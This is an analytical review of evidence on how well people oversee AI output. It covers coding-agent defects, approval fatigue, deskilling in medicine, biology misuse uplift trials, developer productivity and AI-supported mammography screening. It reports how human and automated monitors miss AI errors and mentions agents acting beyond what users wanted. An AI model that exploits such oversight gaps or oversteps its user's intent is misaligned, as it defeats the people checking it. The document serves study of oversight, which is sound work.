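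This was not necessarily because people had become more trusting. The published figures imply that participants with the most leading assistance scored roughly 69% in the second wave, hardly different from before. The unaided group improved by nearly seven points and overtook them. Recchia and colleagues had seen something similar in their second study, where GPT-4's answers seemed to bring the scores of people of very different ability closer together.

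*Human-AI Complementarity* does not track individuals across waves, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker participants dropping out. Some participants had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But workplaces also lose some of their weaker staff and train the rest, so their overseers would probably resemble the third wave more than the first. Most published experiments test people who are new to the task, whom an aid can help most.

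### Checking without finding the fault

People can miss an AI's errors even when they are paying attention. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly failed an automatic check for another, and had a silent defect for the third, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

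Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used the ratings to decide which code to review again.

Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. Checks like these can miss a defect. In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds, so testing it on ordinary charges would not reveal the error. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they failed to recognise it.

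Python skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Practice on the tasks seems to have helped, since participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, however, they saw which of their solutions had failed, and developers at work may not get that feedback.

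Caution may also fade quickly. In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success can undo the effect.

The 9% figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. It also doesn't fully fit their explanation. When the silent defect came before that round's visible failure, participants fixed about 39%. If extra caution had simply worn off, detection should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9%. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people, chance or who was in that group may explain much of why the figure is so low.

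### Attention over a long session

Six programming tasks are short compared with an ordinary day of approving an agent's commands. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands gives a better idea of how oversight changes over many decisions. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout.

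Each tester saw only one planted command, so these percentages compare different people at different points, not the same people before and after they tired. The comparison is fair if the command's timing was random. If testers who hurried through their prompts tended to see the command later, the late group would include more people who hadn't read carefully from the start.

Besides tiredness, a possible cause is that people learn from fifty harmless prompts to expect few dangers, and so need more evidence before they raise an alarm. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving half the testers a break before the planted command, because a rest would help a tired tester but would not undo what the tester had learned. Similarly, the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues studied read faster as the session went on, which could mean that they had become more practised or less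 careful.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they still read some of what the agent shows them. But they can reject a plan because they want something else, so we can't infer from the rejection rate whether they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they liked. Plans are also easier to judge than commands, because they describe in plain language what the agent intends to build, and users usually have an opinion about that.

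Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Unlike the planted-command test, this comparison involves real projects, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. If developers keep manual approval on for their most delicate systems, manual-approval sessions could contain more serious harm even if people and the automated check are equally good at stopping it.

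All these results favour the company's own product. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* was more cautious, conceding that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The check then missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the later test, it missed 11% of the planted commands, which were designed to be clearly dangerous. The company's interest could explain the overall comparison more easily than the drop in testers' refusals over a session, but outside researchers should repeat the test with developers working on their own code.

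### Trust over weeks

Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Usage data are consistent with this, though they have other explanations. Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, so the rejection rate had fallen from 7% to 3% by August 2026. Users may have become more trusting, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that deserved rejection.

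Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let through almost anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

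Experienced users still supervise the agent, however. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. The text of that study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that people with around ten sessions interrupt in 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), and more experienced people in about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

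That would be a sensible way to supervise a mostly reliable agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse. It offers less protection against a command that deletes a database, because the user may interrupt too late. The rise from 5% to 9% may overstate how closely experienced users watch. Suppose the agent takes 5 actions per turn for a new user and 15 for an experienced one, who gives it larger jobs. The new user then interrupts about 10 times per 1,000 actions and the experienced user about 6 times. Both groups may also interrupt mainly to change their instructions rather than to catch errors.

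Trusting a reliable system more is reasonable, since checking every action takes time and effort. The danger is that checking declines faster than errors do. In the earlier example of 1,000 commands, 20 were dangerous and the reviewer caught 60% of them, so 8 got through. If a better agent proposed only 10 dangerous commands but a more relaxed reviewer caught only 20% of them, 8 would still get through. We can't tell from the published usage data whether this has happened, because they count approvals and interruptions but not the dangerous commands that users missed at each level of experience.

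Evidence from computer-aided detection gives some reason to doubt that trust always grows to a harmful level. When Lehman's team excluded each radiologist's first year with the software, the results did not change. But that software marked thousands of harmless spots for every extra cancer it could have helped find. People have much more reason to become complacent about an AI agent whose work is nearly always right.

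### Losing skill over months

The strongest evidence that using AI can reduce unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after.

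The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the change reflects lost skill, a few months of partial reliance on AI reduced their detection rate by about a fifth.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises several objections. The study was not randomised, and it is unclear why some patients were still examined without AI after the software was introduced. Budzyń's team also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. A few busy weeks could lower detection without any loss of skill. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before and slightly more cancers, although there were too few cancers to conclude much from the difference.

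The later group of patients had a higher proportion of men, who had more adenomas than women in this study. That difference should have raised detection, so it strengthens the finding that detection fell. However, the reported margin of error (a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points) is about what one would get by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent. If AI affects some doctors' habits more than others', a sample of 19 doctors leaves more uncertainty than this range reflects.

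A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across. The trial covered 5,013 examinations before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
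|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no detectable change in either group's performance between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed. There could still have been a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which account for much of what AI adds in colonoscopy and might be the first thing a less attentive doctor misses.

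Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who get used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when the boxes are absent, then recover their old search habits after they stop using AI permanently. This would be a temporary change in behaviour rather than a loss of skill, but it would still harm patients whose doctors switch between working with and without AI. An engineer who has an AI reviewer for only some projects is in a similar position.

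A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors did not get worse at examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but noted that the study covered a single centre and that developers of the software took part. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a modest loss of skill from using it.

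Harm is therefore a real possibility, although one study points towards it and two point against it. There seems to be no comparable study of people who oversee AI systems. One may be worth doing, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that the programmers who knew Python best caught the most defects, and one of their interviewees worried that constant use of AI was making those skills "rusty".

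If unaided skill does decline, the decline also distorts later measurements of how much the aid helps. Budzyń's team raised the possibility that some trials of AI in colonoscopy look favourable partly because doctors in the unaided group had already grown used to AI. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives. A year later, the same doctor finds them in 30% of patients with AI and 22% without it. A trial at that point would report a benefit of eight percentage points, although the AI had raised detection by only two. A company could overestimate the benefit of an AI critic in the same way if it compared its engineers' reviews with and without the critic after a year of daily use.

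## Human uplift experiments: which flaws they share

Fading skill can also distort the results of human uplift studies, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. But uplift studies score what people produce, such as a computer program or a laboratory result, rather than how well they judge an AI's work. This affects which of the four flaws carry over and which kind of wrong answer does the most harm.

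### How an uplift study works

In a typical uplift study, one group can use AI and ordinary tools such as search engines, while a control group can use only the ordinary tools. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and uplift is the difference between their average scores. Some researchers report a ratio instead. If 2% of people succeed without AI and 6% succeed with it, the uplift is four percentage points, or a factor of three.

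AI companies use these studies to judge whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) notes that uplift trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards. Reflection, another AI company, used a 20-person trial as one input when it assessed the risk of releasing its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Half the participants used Beam and half used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Other uplift studies measure productivity, which matters to firms buying coding assistants and to anyone forecasting how much AI will speed up AI research.

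Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in 2025 about 16 uplift studies. Six of the studies concerned biology, and seven tried to assess worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest had fewer than 20, and the largest had nearly 5,000. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, and three of the studies will probably remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews may reveal little about the trials that companies run before a release.

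From the interviews, the researchers drew nine challenges and matched each to the kind of validity it threatens.

| Challenge | Validity at risk |
|---|---|
| The task covers only some of the ways to reach a goal | Construct |
| It is unclear what the control group should be allowed to use | Construct |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | External |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI, which also changes over time | Internal, external |
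| The AI system changes during the study | Construct, internal |
| Control participants use AI, or learn from people who do | Internal |
| Participants know they have AI and expect it to help | Internal, external |
| Published reports leave out how the study worked | External |
| Readers apply the results to later models and users | External |

Of the problems they list, Paskov and colleagues consider only the changing AI system to be specific to language models. Trials in other fields have faced the other problems, although the usual remedies don't always work as well here. The list leaves out statistical precision because practitioners were more concerned about other things, but the biology trials show how serious a lack of precision can be.

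### Biology: large gains on a computer, uncertain gains in the laboratory

Early misuse studies asked people to write plans. OpenAI tested 100 participants, and RAND, a research organisation, ran an attack-planning exercise. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so later researchers tested people doing laboratory work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable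 to AI would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

The Los Alamos team concluded that small studies like this one should record how people use AI and where they fail, instead of aiming for statistical significance. For example, while the team was designing the study, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from one AI model to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

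*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instructions were safety training and a statement of each goal. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

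Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Nine successes are too few to measure uplift well. The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

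The trial is more informative about absolute performance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed, but only 4 of 77 did. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 13%, so these novices were clearly less capable with AI than predicted.

The AI group did better than the control group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (*P* = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

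Zhang and Knight's team found much larger gains on computer-based tasks, with models of about the same generation. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or solved programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

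| Trial | Task | Participants | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Making bacteria produce a protein (first attempt) | 10 | 60% | 20% |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and programming on a computer | 57 | About 17% | About 5% |

On many of the computer tasks, the AI alone did better than the people using it, so participants could often have done better by copying its answers, as in the oversight experiments. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. The advantage of AI disappeared on a long virology task for which both groups received the key research paper. The researchers suspect that the paper gave the control group much of what AI would otherwise have supplied, but they had also accidentally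 left out part of the instructions.

Computer and laboratory results may differ because bench work depends on hands-on skill that text can't teach. Consistent with this, both groups in the Hong trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice also contributed. They reanalysed a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, then join them by hand.

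The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because they had requested the right pieces, among others. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage was 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, in which case correct advice would not have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, the models had made mistakes in work that required no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of them.

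### Software: from small exercises to real projects

In the best-known early experiment on coding assistants, Peng and colleagues (2023) had 95 freelance programmers write a small web server with or without GitHub Copilot. Copilot considerably reduced the time they took, according to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026). *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes other early results, including average speed-ups of 21% and 42.3%, but the 21% speed-up was not significant after the researchers accounted for skill and familiarity with the task.

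Programmers at work seldom write a small program from scratch. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore studied 16 developers on projects they had worked on for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers chose 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

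Field evidence on AI assistance in software development is more varied than in computer-aided detection, where promising experiments were followed by disappointment in practice. Cui and colleagues found productivity gains in field experiments but stressed how much the results depended on context. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews other workplace studies and reports effects ranging from none to a 40% rise in completed code changes, including large gains that faded within months. Most of those studies covered assistants built into code editors, not agents that carry out whole tasks. Research summarised in *AIDev* (2026) found that productivity fell by 6.4% when a temporary regional restriction cut off access to language models.

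Productivity gains for individual programmers may not carry over to the firm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less because review became a bottleneck. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. An experiment that stops when the programmer finishes writing code would miss this added work for reviewers, who do the oversight.

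METR tried to update its trial in late 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a new experiment with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before.

| Developers | Estimated effect of AI on time taken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
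| Late 2025, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

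Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for three of them and save 5% on the other seven. The total saving is 18.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks were never available to assign. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and people, which raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%, but its assumptions were chosen to favour a large speed-up.

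### When the AI and the control group keep changing

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may change during a study. Participants in the Hong trial gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 with only days left. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair, but it measured the effect of whatever the companies offered that summer rather than the effect of one model. The problem is worse if only some participants receive an update, or if nobody tells the researchers about it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests even though its name hadn't changed.

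Even a stable model soon goes out of date. The Hong trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Researchers can rerun a set of exam questions on a new model overnight, but a new uplift study requires new participants.

Control groups are changing as well. If people in both groups benefit equally when they use AI,

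measured uplift = effect of using AI × (share of AI group using it − share of control group using it)

If AI raises scores by 10 points, and everyone in the AI group but also 60% of the control group uses it, the study will measure an uplift of only 4 points. Hong and colleagues largely prevented this by blocking AI on the computers they supplied and keeping the groups in separate rooms. Only 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI to help them study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. These controls are harder to maintain in an office, where people work on their own computers and share tips.

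Paying participants for good results can make them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues thought cheating was unlikely because most participants on their written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus, but this may also have given participants less reason to persevere.

As AI becomes part of ordinary tools, it is also less clear what a control group without AI represents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI and was randomly assigned an older or a newer model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 had the same form. Such comparisons are a sensible way to estimate what one more model adds, but a series of them can hide a large total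 change. If five successive models each multiply success by 1.2, each gain looks small, but together they multiply it by about 2.5.

Uplift also depends on how well participants use the AI. In the Hong trial, everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and some hardly used the models. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so poor use may not explain the weak results. Still, a practitioner in the Paskov interviews thought someone new to AI might fail at a task but succeed at it six months later.

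In most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, researchers recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Researchers studying misuse can't recruit a representative group of terrorists, so they use substitutes. Hong's participants came from the Boston area, and 81% were undergraduates. Real attackers might be more determined, better funded or less able. Studies of legitimate work have a milder version of this problem when, for example, they use law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

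### Which of the four flaws carry over

Enriched prevalence is mostly a problem for oversight experiments. Uplift participants who have to write a program or grow cells aren't looking for a few errors among hundreds of sound cases, so they have no threshold for flagging errors that rarity could shift. The problem is weaker, but still present, when participants have to notice that the AI's advice is wrong. If researchers choose tasks on which the AI errs unusually often, they may underestimate its value on other tasks. Rare successes make the Hong trial's estimate of uplift very imprecise, but they don't bias it in the way that common errors bias an oversight experiment.

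Uplift studies also have small samples, although their median of 110 participants is much larger than a reader study with six radiologists. In many uplift studies, each person works either with AI or without it, so differences in ability don't cancel out. If 55 people in each group attempt one task and about half succeed, the margin of error on the uplift is roughly ±19 percentage points. METR's Becker trial had the same people work both ways, which helps, but with 16 developers its confidence interval still ran from 2% to 39%. Zhang and Knight's team used only ten people for the written questions, which made up six of their eight sets of tasks.

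Human uplift experiments also use artificial settings, which can distort the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some steps and never asked anyone to combine the stages into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the supplies, carry out the full steps and combine the stages, and AI might or might not help with that. In software, the early exercises didn't draw on the knowledge that experienced developers have of their own projects. That knowledge probably reduced how much AI could add in METR's first trial. But the studies also used different people, tools and years, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of the setting alone.

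Long use could raise uplift as people learn what AI does well, or lower it as they stop checking for mistakes. The developers who returned for METR's second experiment had a larger estimated speed-up than the newcomers, which would fit learning, but the intervals overlap and the two groups worked on different projects. The fading gains in some workplace studies suggest that uplift falls with use. Over the eight weeks of the Hong trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

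Long-term AI use may also make the control group worse at working without it. A developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. If participants have become slower without AI, a trial will overstate AI's benefit, as in the colonoscopy example.

### Why the dangerous mistake is different

Suppose a misuse study and an oversight study both estimate that AI raises success by 5 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 12. Neither result is statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a harmful effect. A company deciding whether to release a model should ask whether it could accept a 12-point uplift for would-be attackers. If it relies on human reviewers as a safeguard, it should also ask whether they would still catch enough errors if the AI aid made them 2 points worse.

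The same design flaw can therefore make a company too cautious after one kind of study and not cautious enough after another. Giving participants little time or training will usually make AI look less useful. In an oversight study, this may lead the company to trust its reviewers too little and waste effort. In a misuse study, it may lead the company to release a dangerous model. Using skilled and highly motivated participants would make a misuse study's risk estimate more cautious, but would make an oversight study's results too optimistic about ordinary staff.

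The average matters less for misuse as well, since a single successful attacker could do enormous harm. Hong and colleagues made their trial a more demanding test by switching off the models' safety filters, but they warn against using it to estimate the worst case. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), safety researchers at SecureBio argue against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection.

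Estimating the risk of an attack from an uplift figure requires further judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The upper limit of 2.62 from the pooled Hong data is well below fivefold, but it applies to novices using models from mid-2025.

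Overstating misuse uplift also does harm, because stricter safeguards can make models refuse legitimate scientific questions. METR argues that a company can sometimes release a model before a long trial finishes, if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the company can tighten its safeguards later. That reasoning fails for an irreversible release, such as a model whose weights anyone can download.

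## Study designs that measure oversight under working conditions

Uplift trials and short oversight experiments do not establish how well people check an AI's work in their ordinary jobs, where errors are rare and the work goes on for months. A large randomised trial in breast screening has measured something close to this, and modern AI did much better in it than computer-aided detection (CAD) had in American clinics.

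### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. They then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers.

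| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (*P* = 0.031), but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not, with a confidence interval running from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, so the result narrowly met their criterion. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had already analysed the first 80,000 women and found that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

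Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed over the next two years. AI support therefore led to roughly 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Most of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden for more than two years. Finding them early helps the women whose cancers would have become dangerous, but the other cancers would be overdiagnosed.

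*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis by Gommers (2026), offers some reassurance. Most of the additional cancers it reports were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Detection of low-grade in situ cancers, which are especially likely to be overdiagnosed, did not increase. Later screening rounds should also help show whether AI is finding dangerous cancers early, because if it is, those rounds should find fewer of them.

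The interim results came from 16 radiologists at one unit in Malmö, most of them very experienced. Each rolled a die before every session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so differences in skill should largely cancel out. But the confidence intervals account only for chance differences among the women screened, not for differences in how much each radiologist benefits from AI. A less experienced team might benefit more or less.

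### How the AI fitted into the radiologists' work

CAD marked spots on mammograms and left the radiologist's routine otherwise unchanged. The Swedish system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations that scored 8 or more (about 30% of the total). Radiologists read each examination without the marks before looking at them.

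In the interim data, 7% of examinations scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found with AI support. About one in 14 of the women with this score had cancer, compared with one in 1,000 of the women whose mammograms a single radiologist read. A score of 10 was therefore right often enough to justify a careful look, and far more often than CAD's marks were.

Radiologists saw the risk score before they began reading. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI" and expected radiologists to recall women more readily when the score was high and less readily when it was low. A reader following signal detection theory would make the same adjustment.

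The radiologists also had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They did not simply obey the AI, since they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in this group. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

The trial changed the number of readers, the information they had and their instructions at once, so it can't show which change produced the benefit. The arrangement could also miss cancers that the AI scores low, because one radiologist reads those mammograms instead of two, and the low score may reassure that radiologist. In earlier studies of the same software, only about 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening.

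An AI critic could sort code changes in the same way and send the riskiest to two reviewers. This differs from showing the critic's comments to every reviewer, so it would need its own test.

### Did reader studies predict the benefit?

Several reader studies found that modern AI helped readers. The review *Artificial intelligence in mammography* lists a 2019 study by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues that used 240 examinations. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports what appears to be the same study and adds that sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%.

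Gommers later had 12 Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, Bao, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared 71 radiologists, some of whom had AI and others who didn't. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists read breast tomosynthesis scans, which are partly three-dimensional images built from X-rays.

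| Reader study | Examinations | AUC without AI | AUC with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues | 240 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gommers | 150 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Bao and colleagues | 643 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Tomosynthesis study | 240 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Reader studies of CAD found modest benefits or none, and CAD showed no clear benefit in ordinary practice. Reader studies of modern AI found benefits more consistently, and the Swedish trial also found a benefit. Judging by these results, reader studies give a reasonable indication of whether an aid will help.

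Reader studies are a poorer guide to how much AI will help. Sensitivity rose by 5.6 points in Gommers's reader study and by 6.7 points in the trial, but the similarity is partly a coincidence. The reader study compared one radiologist with and without AI, while the trial compared two radiologists without AI to one or two with it. Gommers's radiologists also read without AI first, so practice may have raised their scores with AI. Radiologists' performance in the laboratory may also be easier to improve on than their performance in the clinic. According to *ESR Essentials*, AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies but only matched the original clinical readings when researchers ran it on consecutive screening examinations.

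None of these reader studies tested whether one radiologist could replace two on most examinations. The best evidence for that before the trial came from running the software on old mammograms, where 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10. In the trial's interim data, the figure was 85%. Counting what software flags was a poor guide to CAD's benefit, but it worked well here because the researchers used it to predict which examinations would contain cancers and then tested the radiologists separately.

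There is less evidence from countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a study in Korea's national programme in which radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. This setting is closer to the American use of CAD, which did not raise detection. But the study was not a randomised trial, and extra detections alone do not show that fewer women develop interval cancers.

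### Why such trials are large

Sensitivity depends only on the cases that contain an error, so a study of rare errors needs a very large number of cases. If the true catch rate is *s* and researchers want a margin of error of *m*, they need roughly

errors needed = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*²

Estimating a catch rate of 90% to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 errors. If 0.5% of items contain an error, researchers must collect about 7,000 items to get that many. Comparing people with and without an aid takes many more items. The comparisons below assume two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual threshold of *P* < 0.05.

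| Aim | Errors needed | Items needed at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 90% catch rate to within 10 points | 35 | 7,000 |
| Detect a rise from 80% to 90% | 390 | 78,000 |
| Detect a rise from 80% to 85% | 1,800 | 360,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they ignore differences among reviewers. The Swedish interim analysis included 80,000 women, yet the 20% rise in cancer detection was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.052).

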